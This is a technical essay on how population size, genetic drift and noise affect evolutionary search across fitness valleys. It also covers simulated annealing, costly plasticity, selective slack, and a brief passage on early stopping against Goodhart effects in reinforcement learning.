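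Rozen and colleagues therefore also simulated populations of the same effective sizes on landscapes of known shape. Some small populations ended up fitter than the best large ones on the rugged landscape, but none did on the smooth one. Adding harmful mutations made no difference, so the small populations did not get ahead by crossing valleys. Carriers of those mutations never survived long enough to produce a fitter mutant.

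### Why the biggest first gain can be a trap

Genetic drift in the usual sense does not explain the result either. With an effective population size of 500,000, drift outweighs selection only for fitness differences below about 0.000002. A typical useful mutation in such experiments has an advantage of around 0.1, so selection could easily separate the types. Chance matters here because it determines which useful mutation arises first.

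Jain, Krug and Park (2010), in *Evolutionary advantage of small populations on complex fitness landscapes*, show how this works with three genes. One mutation gives a large immediate gain $s_2$, and the other two each give a smaller gain $s_1$. With $s_2 = 0.25$ and $s_1 = 0.1$, the fitnesses are as follows.

| Mutations present | Fitness |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| One of the two small-gain mutations | 1.10 |
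| The large-gain mutation alone | 1.25 |
| Any two | 1.21 |
| All three | 1.33 |

A greedy search takes the large gain and gets stuck at 1.25, because adding either of the other mutations lowers fitness to 1.21. A search that starts with a small gain can climb from 1.10 to 1.21 to 1.33.

Suppose that each mutation occurs with probability $\mu = 0.00001$ per individual and generation. In a population of 1,000, a given mutation arises about once in 100 generations, and most new mutants die out by chance while they are still rare. The first one to become common usually takes over before it meets a competitor. A new mutant's chance of surviving this early stage is roughly twice its advantage, so the large-gain mutation wins with probability

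$$P_0 \approx \frac{s_2}{s_2 + 2s_1} = \frac{0.25}{0.45} \approx 0.56$$

In a population of 100,000, each mutation arises about once per generation. All three spread at the same time, and the one with the 25% advantage outgrows the others. Biologists call this competition between useful mutants clonal interference. Jain and colleagues derive the probability that a population of size $N$ takes the large gain first:

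$$P(N) \approx 1 - (1-P_0)\,e^{-Q}, \qquad Q = 2N\mu\,\frac{s_2}{s_1}\,\ln(N s_1)$$

As $N$ grows, $P(N)$ approaches 1, so very large populations follow a fully greedy update rule and all end on the same low peak. Smaller populations take different routes, some of which lead to higher peaks.

Jain and colleagues also simulated the model with smaller gains of 0.05 and 0.02. Eleven of twenty populations of 1,000 (55%) went to the low peak, compared with nineteen of twenty populations of 10,000 (95%). The formula gives 62% and 97%, respectively.

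### How long the advantage lasts, and how common it is

The small populations in this model start behind because useful mutations take longer to appear in them. They then lead on average from about generation 2,000 until some time after generation 100,000, when the large populations have begun to leave the low peak. Leaving it takes a rare double mutant, which arises sooner in a larger population. With the fitnesses in the table, the wait is roughly 130,000 generations for a population of 10,000 and ten times as long for a population of 1,000. The experiment with *E. coli* ended long before this could happen. Jain and colleagues estimate that large populations would need about a billion cells to catch up within an experiment of 1,000 generations.

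They built their three-gene landscape to contain a trap, so it cannot show how common such traps are. To find out, they simulated evolution on 10,000 landscapes with random fitnesses. On average, larger populations were ahead at every point in time. A regressional failure would produce this result, since the largest first gain is an imperfect guide but still the best one. The harmful result, in which a small population leads for a while, occurred on 20–30% of the landscapes where the best genotype differs from the worst in all three genes, and on about half that share when the best genotype could be anywhere.

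A population can also be too small to benefit. Handel and Rozen (2009), in *The impact of population size on the evolution of asexual microbes*, simulated populations that started each growth cycle with 100, 10,000 or a million cells, running each size 100 times on each of 50 rugged landscapes. The medium populations finished above the large ones in 22% of runs overall, and in 2% to 54% of runs depending on the landscape. The smallest populations finished above the large ones in only 0.3% of runs, because most small populations were still far from any peak when the simulation ended. On a nearly smooth landscape, the advantage of medium size disappeared.

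These results all depend on competition between useful mutants, but population size can matter without it. Servajean and Bitbol (2023), in *Impact of population size on early adaptation in rugged fitness landscapes*, studied populations in which mutations are so rare that each one spreads or dies out before the next arises. Size then affects only the amount of genetic drift. They found that the first peak a population reaches is often highest at some intermediate size, both on model landscapes with few peaks and on some measured ones, although average fitness in the very long run always rises with size.

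Stronger selection on immediate gain can thus give a worse result, but only on some landscapes and for a limited time. The evidence from models is much firmer than the evidence from living populations, which here comes from a single experiment with six large populations per medium.

### Stopping early in machine learning

Engineers choose their measures for a purpose, so Goodhart's law applies to machine learning without borrowing a goal from elsewhere, and one remedy is to stop optimising before the measure and the goal diverge. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) studied programs that learn to act by maximising a reward in small simulated worlds, such as grids and branching trees. They gave each program a proxy reward that differed from the true one and increased the optimisation pressure step by step. In 19.3% of about 30,000 cases, the true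 reward rose and then fell. They explain that the search at first moves in a direction that raises both rewards, but then reaches the limits of what is possible in that world and has to turn, and the new direction may lower the true reward. They derived a rule that stops training when the proxy improves too little for each unit of change in behaviour. The threshold depends on how far the proxy could differ from the true reward, which the engineer has to estimate. The rule prevented every fall, but stopping early also lost 10–44% of the true reward on average, depending on the kind of world. They also varied how heavily the objective discounts later rewards. Short-sighted objectives led to slightly smaller falls in true reward, but the correlation was only 0.07, so the objective's horizon explained less than 1% of the variation. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) sets out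 a formal version of the law that needs no independence assumption and is not tied to one way of learning.

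## How does noise carry a search across a short-run loss?

The small populations of *E. coli* that overtook large ones probably did so by taking a different uphill step first, not by losing fitness. But chance can also carry a population through a loss of fitness. In the row of types D–A–B–C, a population at A has to pass through B, which is 1% less fit, to reach C. Very occasionally, the carriers of B are lucky for so many generations that no A is left.

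### How often the less fit type wins

Suppose one individual in a population of $N$ mutates from A to B. In the end its descendants either die out or make up the whole population, which biologists call fixation. The standard formula for the probability of fixation is

$$\pi = \frac{1 - e^{-2s}}{1 - e^{-2Ns}}$$

where $s$ is the mutant's advantage over the type it competes with and $N$ is the effective population size. For a useful mutation in a large population this is close to $2s$. For a neutral mutation it comes to $1/N$, because every individual has the same chance of becoming the ancestor of the whole later population. B has an $s$ of −0.01.

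| Population size | Chance that one B mutant fixes | Chance for a neutral mutant |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.0032 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 4 in 100 billion | 0.001 |

In a population of ten, B is nearly as likely as a neutral mutation to spread to every individual. In a population of a hundred, where its fitness disadvantage is at the noise floor of $1/N_e$, it is about a third as likely as a neutral mutation to do so. In a population of a thousand, selection is practically certain to remove it.

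The formula doesn't include the fitness of C, so a mutation that lowers fitness by 1% has the same chance of fixing whether or not it leads to a great improvement. Once B has fixed, a mutation to C greatly increases fitness, and selection favours it in the ordinary way.

If the better type is several mutations away, the number of routes to it matters too. *The pace of evolution across fitness valleys* (Gokhale, Iwasa and colleagues, 2010) compares a level path, on which the mutations must occur in one fixed order, with a valley that can be crossed in any order. Five mutations can occur in 120 different orders. For a population of 100 and a final advantage of 10%, the paper's equations imply that a valley about 4% deep takes no longer to cross than the level path. In this model, though, all the intermediates are equally unfit, so only the first of the five steps lowers fitness.

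### Stochastic tunnelling

A population can cross from A to C without B ever fixing. A handful of B carriers may produce a C mutant before they die out, and C then takes over from A directly. Population geneticists call this stochastic tunnelling, and it is much faster than waiting for B to fix. If each mutation in the row occurs with probability 0.00001 per individual per generation, the rate used earlier for the three-gene trap, fixing B would take a population of 1,000 more than two trillion generations. Cancer researchers developed much of the theory because a normal cell has two working copies of each tumour suppressor gene, and losing one often makes no difference, while losing both may let the cell outgrow its neighbours.

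Weissman, Desai and colleagues (2009), in *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys*, explain the probability of tunnelling with a rough count of births. Each birth in the B lineage is another chance of a mutation to C, so the probability depends on how many births occur before the lineage disappears. Most lineages disappear within a few generations. If B were neutral, a lineage would survive for $T$ generations with probability about $1/T$. A lineage that did would have about $T$ members by then, and so about $T^2$ births in total.

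Let $\mu$ be the rate of mutation from B to C and $s$ the advantage of C over A. It takes roughly $1/(\mu s)$ births to produce a C mutant that survives its risky early generations. A neutral lineage therefore has to last about $1/\sqrt{\mu s}$ generations, which happens with probability $\sqrt{\mu s}$. *Spatial Moran models I. Stochastic tunneling in the neutral case* (2015) gives the matching result for cells that only need to acquire two mutations, whether or not they then spread. The family of a singly mutated cell has to reach size $1/\sqrt{\mu}$, which happens with probability $\sqrt{\mu}$.

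A costly mutation puts a ceiling on the lineage. If B is less fit by $\delta$, its carriers almost never number more than about $1/\delta$, which is 100 in the example. About one lineage in a hundred gets that far. It then has some 10,000 births behind it, and the chance that these include a successful C mutant is about $10{,}000 \times 0.00001 \times 0.1$, or 1%. Multiplying the two gives one chance in 10,000 for each B mutant. The exact calculation joins the neutral and the costly case:

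$$p = \frac{-\delta + \sqrt{\delta^2 + 4\mu s}}{2} \;\approx\; \begin{cases} \sqrt{\mu s} & \text{if } \delta \text{ is much smaller than } 2\sqrt{\mu s} \\[4pt] \mu s/\delta & \text{if } \delta \text{ is much larger} \end{cases}$$

Yoh Iwasa, Franziska Michor and Martin Nowak had published a formula in 2004 that agrees with this one when $\delta$ and $\mu$ are small. Both formulas are for models in which a useful mutant survives with probability $s$. In the Wright–Fisher model, this probability is $2s$ and $p$ also doubles, so a B mutant succeeds about twice in 10,000 tries.

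A population produces $N\mu$ mutants of type B per generation, so it tunnels to C at a rate of $N\mu p$. If D did not exist, a population at A would wait this long on average:

| Population size | Average wait for C, in generations | Usual way across |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 210,000 | B fixes first |
| 100 | 330,000 | B fixes first |
| 300 | 1.4 million | Mostly tunnelling |
| 1,000 | 500,000 | Tunnelling |
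| 10,000 | 50,000 | Tunnelling |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | Tunnelling |

Tunnelling becomes the more common way across at a population size of about 230. The wait is longest just above that size, because selection already prevents B from fixing and B mutants are still too rare for one of them to tunnel soon.

Failed attempts take up almost all of the wait. *Crossing a fitness valley in a changing environment* (2025) describes a crossing as very rare but fast, and in the example a B lineage that succeeds typically lives for only about 100 generations before crossing. The study also shows that a valley is harder to define when conditions change, because an intermediate type that is less fit on average may still grow for a while in a favourable phase, which gives it more births in which to mutate.

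Wider valleys are less of an obstacle than one might expect if they are shallow. Weissman and colleagues extend the count of births to three mutations. With the rates used here and neutral intermediates, a first mutant succeeds with a probability of 0.001 if one more mutation is needed and 0.0001 if two are. The extra mutation makes success only ten times less likely, even though its own probability is 0.00001. If every intermediate has a 1% fitness disadvantage, an extra mutation makes success a thousand times less likely.

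All of this assumes asexual reproduction. With sexual reproduction, two individuals who each carry one of the mutations can have a child with both, which gives the population another way across. But recombination also separates the two mutations when a double mutant mates with an ordinary individual. If this happens often enough, a very large population may never cross.

### The choice between a dead end and a valley

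A population of 1,000 at A would on average produce a successful D mutant within about 1,700 generations, and after that C is much harder to reach. The 500,000-generation wait for C therefore matters less than whether the population reaches C before a successful D mutant appears.

Ochs and Desai (2015), in *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations*, modelled an asexual population of constant size that can evolve along two paths. It can acquire a mutation with an immediate advantage, or a neutral or harmful mutation followed by a second one with a larger advantage. Individuals that mix the two paths are very unfit, so the population completes only one of them. Ochs and Desai calculated the probability that the population takes the second path, called valley crossing, and compared their formulas with 1,000 simulated populations for each set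 of conditions.

The row D–A–B–C has exactly this shape, with D as the dead end. If the population is so small that it moves from one fixed type to the next, and all the mutation rates are equal, the probability of reaching C is

$$P = \left[\,1 + \frac{\pi_{AD}}{\pi_{AB}}\left(1 + \frac{\pi_{BA}}{\pi_{BC}}\right)\right]^{-1}$$

where $\pi_{AD}$ is the chance that a D mutant fixes in a population of A, and so on. The last fraction allows for populations that reach B and then return to A. For very large populations, the formula is

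$$P = 1 - e^{-2N\Gamma}$$

The number $\Gamma$ increases with the two mutation rates on the path across the valley and with the advantage of C, and it decreases with the cost of B and the advantage of D. In the example it is about 0.00000017. These formulas, together with the one for tunnelling, give the following odds:

| Population size | Chance of reaching C instead of D |
|---|---|
| 10 | 32% |
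| 100 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 100,000 | 3% |
| 1 million | 29% |
| 10 million | 97% |

Ochs and Desai report that this pattern holds generally. Populations of intermediate size are the greediest, while smaller and larger ones are more likely to cross a short-run loss. The update rule is equally short-sighted in every row of the table, although Ochs and Desai describe the pattern as a difference in how "farsighted" evolution is.

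Small populations escape the dead end because selection is weak in them. With no selection, a population wandering at random along the row would reach C before D one time in three. At a size of ten the chance is 32%, so selection has almost no influence on where the population goes and does little to keep it from crossing a valley.

Selection in a population of ten million is fully effective. It keeps B down to about one individual in a thousand, but that is still 10,000 individuals, and they produce a C mutant about every ten generations. One in five or six of these mutants survives. D needs about 270 generations to take over, which usually leaves time for C to get started. Selection then favours C over D because C's immediate advantage is larger. The population has in effect searched all the double mutants as well as the single ones, and selection has acted greedily on the results. The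 population crosses the valley by trying more candidates at once, not because selection is weaker.

At intermediate population sizes, neither of these helps. Ochs and Desai note that the chance of crossing does not begin to rise as soon as tunnelling sets in. A larger population produces more B and D mutants in the same proportion. As long as the outcome depends on which successful mutant arises first, the odds stay near 0.0002/0.058, or 0.3%, whatever the population size. They improve only when the population is so large that D mutants appear quickly and the time D takes to spread becomes the main limit.

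The simulations support part of this curve better than the rest. Ochs and Desai plot the full curve, with its dip, from simulations with a neutral intermediate, so it describes a plateau. They also simulated very large populations with intermediates that reduce fitness, and the formula with $\Gamma$ predicted those results well over a wide range of conditions. They cite Szendro and colleagues, who simulated evolution on a landscape derived from experiments. The outcome became more predictable as populations grew beyond a certain size and less predictable again beyond a second, much larger size, as one would expect if the largest populations begin to find double mutants.

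Jain and colleagues found that large populations all climbed the same low peak. Those populations were big enough for the best single mutant to win every time, but too small to find a double mutant before the single mutant won. They belong to the greedy middle of the size range, so the finding doesn't contradict the last rows of the table.

The population size needed depends mainly on the mutation rate. In the example, a population needs about two million individuals for an even chance of reaching C. If mutations were ten times rarer, it would need about 140 million, because $\Gamma$ contains the product of two mutation rates. Bacteria, viruses and tumour cells can reach such numbers, but large animals generally can't. Weissman and colleagues also note that very little is known about which landscapes are typical in nature, so nobody can say how often a population faces a choice of this kind.

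### Wright's shifting balance

Sewall Wright thought that many small populations could cross a fitness valley that one large population could not. In his shifting balance theory, from the early 1930s, a species is divided into local populations, or demes, with little migration between them. In the first phase, genetic drift takes some deme across a valley. In the second, selection within that deme carries it up the higher peak. In the third, the deme grows and sends out more migrants than the others do, and these migrants spread its new combination of genes through the species.

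The table shows why this is attractive. One population of 1,000 has a 0.3% chance of reaching C before D. If it is split into ten isolated demes of 100, each deme has a 5% chance, and the chance that at least one of them finds C is about 40%. With a hundred demes of that size, it is 99%. Drift is still undirected in every deme, and most of them end up at D. The gain comes from running many trials and then selecting among the results.

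However, the demes have to stay isolated while this goes on. A deme of 100 produces a D mutant about once in 1,000 generations. If D migrants arrive more often than that, the deme is more likely to reach the dead end than it would be on its own. But after a deme has found C, migration has to be frequent enough to spread it. *Quantifying the Role of Population Subdivision in Evolution on Rugged Fitness Landscapes* examines this trade-off for asexual populations on landscapes that have a valley or plateau but no dead end. Subdivision speeds up the crossing most when the ratio of migration to mutation is within a certain range.

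In 1997 the evolutionary biologists Jerry Coyne, Nicholas Barton and Michael Turelli published a long critique of Wright's theory. They accepted that drift can sometimes take a population from one peak to another, but they doubted the three-phase sequence as a whole, especially the third phase. Wright had in mind sexual species, in which a successful combination of genes doesn't spread easily. A type C migrant among A individuals has to mate with them, and many of its descendants inherit only half of the combination, which makes them worse off than their neighbours. Coyne, Barton and Turelli also found few cases in nature that require Wright's explanation, and they argued that ordinary selection in large populations accounts for most adaptations.

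Michael Wade and Charles Goodnight replied in 1998 that the conditions for Wright's theory are common, because natural species often live in small, partly separate groups and the effect of a gene often depends on other genes. In 1991 they had published a study of flour beetles in which the more productive laboratory populations sent out more migrants. Productivity rose compared with populations that exchanged migrants evenly. This is evidence that something like the third phase can work, but the experimenters arranged the migration themselves, and the study doesn't show that any of the populations had crossed a valley first. Coyne, Barton and Turelli published a further rebuttal in 2000.

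The critique is about how often the process happens in nature, and its case there is the stronger one, because a theory with three phases needs examples that show all three. The critique doesn't change the arithmetic of many separate trials. A search designer can keep the trials apart for as long as necessary and then copy the best result.

### Simulated annealing

A designer can also build noise into a search's rule. Scott Kirkpatrick, Daniel Gelatt and Mario Vecchi did this in 1983 with simulated annealing, which they used for problems such as laying out the parts of a computer and finding short routes through many cities. The name comes from metalworking, where slow cooling lets the atoms of a hot metal settle into a more regular arrangement.

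The method is plain local search with one change. When the search draws a neighbour that is worse by an amount $d$, it still moves there with probability

$$e^{-d/T}$$

where $T$ is a number called the temperature. At a very high temperature the search accepts nearly everything and wanders at random. At a temperature of zero it never accepts a loss. On the row D–A–B–C, the probabilities of accepting the three downhill steps are:

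| Temperature | A to B (loss 0.01) | D to A (loss 0.03) | C to B (loss 0.11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 74% | 33% |
| 0.01 | 37% | 5% | 0.002% |
| 0.001 | 0.005% | 1 in 10 trillion | practically never |

At a temperature of 0.01, a search that starts in the dead end at D reaches C after about 140 attempted moves on average and stays there for a long time. At 0.1 it reaches C sooner but soon leaves again. At 0.001 it would need about $5 \times 10^{17}$ attempted moves to get out of D. Searches therefore usually start at a high temperature, so that they can leave poor regions, and the temperature is lowered gradually, so that they settle in a good one.

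There is a guarantee that this works, if the cooling is slow enough. Stuart and Donald Geman proved a version of it in 1984, and in 1988 Bruce Hajek found the exact condition for a schedule of the form

$$T_t = \frac{c}{\ln(1+t)}$$

where $t$ counts the moves. The probability that the search is at a best solution approaches 1 if $c$ is at least as large as the depth of the deepest trap, and otherwise it doesn't. The depth of a trap is how far the search has to descend before it can reach something better. For D it is 0.04, the drop from 1.03 to 0.99.

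With $c = 0.04$, the temperature falls to 0.01 after 54 moves and to 0.005 after about 3,000, but takes 485 million moves to reach 0.002 and more than $10^{17}$ to reach 0.001. For four types this hardly matters, because 0.01 is already cold enough. But a large problem may have deep traps and many good solutions whose scores differ only slightly, and the temperature has to fall to about the size of those differences before the search clearly favours the better solutions. If the deepest trap is twenty times as deep as the smallest difference that matters, this takes 485 million moves. In that many steps, a computer could check every one of the million genotypes of a twenty-gene landscape hundreds of times. In practice, people cool much faster, for instance by multiplying the temperature by 0.95 at regular intervals, and give up the guarantee.

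In biology, a smaller population acts like a higher temperature. If mutations are rare and each is as likely as its reverse, the fixation formula implies that, in the long run, a population of $N$ individuals spends time at each type in proportion to $e^{2(N-1)f}$, where $f$ is the type's fitness. For annealing at a fixed temperature $T$, the corresponding expression is $e^{f/T}$. The population therefore behaves like a search at a temperature of $1/(2(N-1))$, which is 0.056 for ten individuals and 0.005 for a hundred. The comparison holds only while types fix one after another, so it leaves out tunnelling.

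A population of ten on this row would spend 63% of its time at C, 18% at D, 10% at A and 9% in the valley at B. Drift brings the population to C but also carries it away again, after about 330,000 generations on average. A program can store the best solution it has found and return to it at the end of the run, but the population has no such record, so it stays at C only if it grows large enough for selection to hold it there.

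## Can noise shelter a costly trait until it pays off?

In the row D–A–B–C, type B was always less fit than A, and only a further mutation could make up for the loss. A change in the environment can also do this. A bacterium that keeps a gene for digesting a sugar it rarely encounters uses a little energy to copy the gene, so it grows slightly more slowly than a neighbour without the gene. If the usual sugar runs out, the gene's benefit may far outweigh the earlier loss in growth.

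Selection works against the gene for as long as the usual sugar lasts. Biologists disagree about whether selection can directly favour evolvability, the ability to adapt to new conditions, because its benefits lie in an unknown future (Draghi and Wagner, 2008). In his main post on Fruit of Preterition, Renshaw-Whitman argues that noise can get round this problem. He suggests that if selection is noisy enough, a type that does better in the long run can keep enough of its population to "wait out" one that does better at first.

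### The window

His argument starts from the noise floor of about $1/N_e$, which he writes as a condition on the difference in fitness, $s$, between two types:

$$|s|\,N_e \ge 1$$

The threshold arises because selection has limited time to act. In an earlier post on Fruit of Preterition, Renshaw-Whitman shows that the effect of selection in a single generation, divided by the typical random change, is about $s\sqrt{N_e}$. Over $t$ generations, the effect of selection grows like $t$ and the random changes grow like $\sqrt t$, so the ratio rises to about $s\sqrt{N_e t}$. But after roughly $N_e$ generations, chance alone has usually removed one of the two types. Setting $t = N_e$ gives a final ratio of $sN_e$, and selection mostly decides the outcome only if this ratio is above 1.

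Now suppose that the environment changes from time to time, and that organisms which adapt slowly suffer a fitness penalty $\delta w$. A mutation removes the penalty but costs each carrier $s$. Renshaw-Whitman sets three conditions for the mutation to survive and spread:

1. The cost is below the noise floor, so that selection can't reliably remove the mutation: $sN_e \le 1$.
2. The benefit is above the noise floor, so that selection can favour the mutation: $\delta w\, N_e \ge 1$.
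3. The benefit is at least as large as the cost: $\delta w \ge s$.

Together they give a window of population sizes:

$$\frac{1}{\delta w} \;\le\; N_e \;\le\; \frac{1}{s}$$

For a trait that lowers fitness by 1% at first and later raises it by 10%, the window of population sizes runs from 10 to 100. In a population of 10, a new mutation with a 10% advantage has a 21% chance of fixing, about twice that of a neutral one. In smaller populations, the advantage makes less difference. In populations much larger than 100, the trait has almost no chance of fixing while it still lowers fitness, as with type B, which was also 1% less fit. If the trait lowers fitness by only 0.1% at first, the window runs from 10 to 1,000.

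Renshaw-Whitman calls this "a very heuristic derivation". He expects most real changes of this kind to be practically neutral in the short run. He also expects selection to distinguish them only over long periods, through subtler effects than the inequality describes.

The inequality also compares only the sizes of the disadvantage and the benefit, not how long each lasts. Suppose the trait gives a 1% disadvantage for 500 generations and then a 10% advantage for 20. Its carriers lose more than they gain, because $500 \times 0.01 = 5$ while $20 \times 0.10 = 2$. The advantage would have to last 50 generations to offset the loss. Renshaw-Whitman's later post accounts for duration by averaging the benefit over a whole cycle of environmental change.

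### A wait of 500 generations

The upper bound on population size is the more surprising part of the argument, because it implies that a large population can't keep the trait. In a simple case that shows how far this is true, half of a population carries a trait that reduces fitness by 1%, and conditions that favour the trait arrive after 500 generations.

In a very large population, chance hardly matters. The ratio of carriers to others shrinks by a factor of about $e^{-st}$, which is $e^{-5}$ or 0.0067 after 500 generations. In a small population, one type will usually have taken over by then. The fixation formula for a type that starts with a share $p$ of the population is

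$$\pi(p) = \frac{1 - e^{-2Nsp}}{1 - e^{-2Ns}}$$

with $s = -0.01$ for the costly trait. The last column of the table shows the trait's chances if it starts with a single carrier, as type B did, instead of half the population.

| Population size | Carriers after 500 generations, if half carry the trait at the start | Chance that a single new carrier's descendants take over |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Everyone (48%) or no one | 9% |
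| 50 | Everyone (38%) or no one | 1.2% |
| 100 | Everyone (27%) or, nearly always otherwise, no one | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | Usually no one | 4 in 100 billion |
| 10,000 | About 70 on average, but no one in about a quarter of cases | Practically none |
| 1,000,000 | About 6,700 | Practically none |

A population of 50 is well inside the window. Noise shelters the trait there in the sense that the whole population may be carrying it when conditions change, but in 62% of cases the population has lost it completely by then. A population of a million is far outside the window, and selection reduces the trait's share from 50% to about 0.7%. Even so, thousands of carriers remain in practically every case.

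If the trait now gives a 10% advantage, those carriers make up half of the large population again after about 50 generations. A population of 50 that has lost the trait must wait for a new mutation. At the mutation rate used earlier, 0.00001 per individual and generation, one arises every 2,000 generations and fewer than one in five of them spreads, so the average wait is about 11,000 generations. If the change kills everyone without the trait, the large population shrinks to 6,700 and survives, while the small one dies out in 62% of cases.

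The upper bound matters much more for a trait that has only just appeared. In a population of a million, a single new carrier's descendants have no realistic chance of becoming the majority before the trait becomes beneficial. In a population of 50 the chance is 1.2%, compared with 2% for a neutral mutation. But so few individuals produce mutants that one takes over only about once in 170,000 generations.

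A large population doesn't need the trait to become common in advance, because mutation keeps supplying it. In a population of a million, ten new carriers arise per generation and selection removes about 1% of existing carriers, so their number settles at around 1,000 and stays there however long it takes for the trait to become useful. Once the trait gives its 10% advantage, carriers grow to half the population in about 70 generations.

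The trait lasts in the large population because a 1% disadvantage acts slowly. Over 20 generations, it lowers a share of 50% only to 45%. Renshaw-Whitman's argument about waiting out a rival mainly concerns advantages that appear within a handful of generations, and a trait with a slight disadvantage hardly needs noise to survive that long.

Population size has surprisingly little effect on how long the last carriers hold on. Their number falls exponentially, so a population a thousand times as large keeps them only about 690 generations longer, while halving the cost roughly doubles the time. *The loss of adaptive plasticity during long periods of environmental stasis* (2007) reaches a similar result for an ability that is useful only rarely. The expected time until a population loses the ability depends on the population size $N$ only through its logarithm. The main term is

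$$\frac{1}{m + s/2}$$

where $m$ is the rate at which mutations destroy the ability and $s$ is the advantage of being without it. For an $s$ of 0.01 and a much smaller $m$, the term is about 200 generations. Without any cost, and with an $m$ of 0.00001, it rises to 100,000 generations. Mutations therefore set a limit even for a trait whose cost is too small for selection to matter, since selection does nothing to repair an ability that nobody is using.

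### A costly ability that selection builds by accident

That example started with half the population carrying the trait, but didn't explain how the trait could have become so common while it was costly. Rago, Kouvaris and colleagues (2019) describe one way this could happen in *How adaptive plasticity evolves when selected against*. They studied plasticity, the ability to develop differently under different conditions. Some short-lived insects, for instance, have one form in spring and another in summer. Each individual lives through only one season, so it never benefits from being able to develop the other form.

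In their computer model, an organism receives a cue $C$ from its environment and develops the trait value

$$P = a + bC$$

The intercept $a$ is inborn and the slope $b$ measures plasticity. An organism is fitter if $P$ is close to the value its environment requires, but it loses fitness in proportion to the size of $b$. A slope of the right size produces the required trait value in all ten environments.

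A small example shows how the slope can evolve. Suppose the required value always equals the cue, so the best long-term solution is $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. A population starts with both at zero, in an environment where the cue is 2. Raising either $a$ or $b$ brings the trait value closer to 2. If the cue then changes to −2, lowering $a$ again helps, but raising $b$ still helps too. Over many changes of environment, the adjustments to $a$ largely cancel, while the adjustments to $b$ add up.

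If an environment lasts long enough, selection undoes this progress. The population first reaches the right trait value through a mixture of $a$ and $b$. Selection then favours mutants that reach the same value through $a$ alone, because they avoid the cost of plasticity. By the time the environment changes, the slope is back at zero.

Rago and colleagues saw both outcomes in simulated populations of 1,000. When the environment changed every generation, the populations evolved the best long-term slope, even though plasticity was costly and no individual ever met two environments. When it changed every 4,000 generations on average, they lost their plasticity each time. With mutations a hundred times smaller, populations kept their plasticity even at this slow rate, because they couldn't finish adapting to one environment before the next arrived, but they took much longer to evolve the right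 slope.

One explanation would be lineage selection, in which plastic and inflexible lines of descent coexist and the plastic ones survive more changes of environment. To rule this out, Rago and colleagues repeated the simulations with a single genotype that produced one mutant at a time. The mutant replaced its parent if it was fitter and disappeared otherwise. The results were much the same.

This second version of the model is local search on a changing landscape. It accepts only immediate improvements and has no genetic drift that could shelter a worse type. Its update rule is as short-sighted as before, but slow adaptation is enough for it to produce organisms that can cope with environments they have never met. Rago and colleagues compare slow adaptation to a low learning rate in machine learning, where a system that changes only a little after each example is less likely to fit the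 latest example at the expense of earlier ones.

Rago and colleagues predict that larger populations and stronger selection would work against plasticity, because both speed up adaptation to the present environment. Renshaw-Whitman's upper bound suggests a similar effect, but for a different reason. His bound requires chance to hide the cost of the trait, whereas in Rago and colleagues' model, the benefit of each mutation that adds plasticity already exceeds its cost in the present environment when it spreads. The model therefore doesn't show selection favouring a trait with a net cost now because it will be useful later.

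The cost itself is also in some doubt. Rago and colleagues note that experiments have found no cost of plasticity for the great majority of traits. They included a cost to make the test harder, and they argue that unreliable cues would have a similar effect. Without a cost, the short and the long run no longer conflict, because plastic and inflexible organisms with the right trait value are equally fit in the present environment.

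### Selective slack

Fruit of Preterition uses "selective slack" to mean the room that a noise floor leaves for less than ideal traits. Renshaw-Whitman applies it mainly to the parts of an organism that can compete with one another, such as stretches of DNA that copy themselves within the genome. He calls the organism an agent and these parts subagents.

Suppose that a change gives a subagent an advantage of $s$ over its rivals and lowers the fitness of its host by $r \times s$. The advantage has to be large enough for selection among the subagents to spread it. The harm has to be small enough for selection among the hosts to miss it. If there are $N_{\text{sub}}$ subagents and $N_{\text{host}}$ hosts, the change can persist when

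$$\frac{1}{N_{\text{sub}}} \;\le\; s \;\le\; \frac{1}{r\,N_{\text{host}}}$$

Selection among hosts is less precise than selection among their subagents, because hosts are fewer and usually take longer to reproduce. With 10,000 hosts of 100 subagents each, there are a million subagents. If $r$ is 1, so that the host loses as much as the subagent gains, selfish advantages between 0.0001% and 0.01% can persist. If the host loses only a hundredth of what the subagent gains, the upper limit rises to 1%.

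The value of $r$ depends on how much influence each part has. Renshaw-Whitman compares a part that can block a vital process to a member with a veto, for which $r$ is around 1. In a "parliament" where many parts share influence equally, $r$ is close to 1 divided by their number. If other parts can fully take over a part's work, $r$ is near zero, at least until those other parts misbehave too. Organisms therefore need to police their most influential parts most strictly.

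Some of what persists in this slack later becomes useful. Renshaw-Whitman's favourite example is introns, stretches of DNA within a gene that the cell copies along with the rest of the gene, then cuts out of the copy before using it. He describes them as genetic parasites that evolved their own means of splicing, and as likely ancestors of the more advanced splicing machinery that cells now rely on. Noise may have let such parasites persist while they were slightly harmful. Introns are a memorable example because we know they led to something useful, so we can't use them to estimate how often slack does so.

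### Does selection favour being easy to improve?

Renshaw-Whitman also makes the stronger claim that if selection can act on only so many differences at once, lineages should evolve to use that limited capacity well. He calls this selection for selectability, meaning that selection shapes both traits and the kinds of variation that mutations produce. For example, if an environment keeps alternating between favouring one trait and favouring another, a genome that can switch with a single common mutation readapts sooner than one that needs three rare mutations in the right order.

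Renshaw-Whitman's boldest example is the fragility of many cells, whose chemical pathways all run through a small core of reactions. A mutation that damages the core is often fatal. This fragility may be a side effect of a core that works very well. He suggests that it may also have evolved because a quick death removes a harmful mutation at once, rather than over many generations of selection against its carriers. He gives about a 30% chance that the fragility evolved for this kind of long-run benefit.

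In the discussion under his later post, a reader objected that selection for selectability is seldom a major force in living things. The reader argued that a variant that makes later mutations more useful usually spreads for some other reason, most often because it is directly beneficial. The reader allowed for some exceptions. The variant might be neutral or beneficial in itself, or it might sit so close on the genome to the mutations it improves that offspring inherit them together. Strong selection in asexual organisms could also provide exceptions.

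A variant that improves other mutations can spread with their help only if it is inherited along with them. Suppose a variant doubles the chance of useful mutations. In an asexual population, when a useful mutation arises in a carrier of the variant, the two spread together. In a sexual population, mating soon separates them, and the mutation can spread without the variant that helped produce it.

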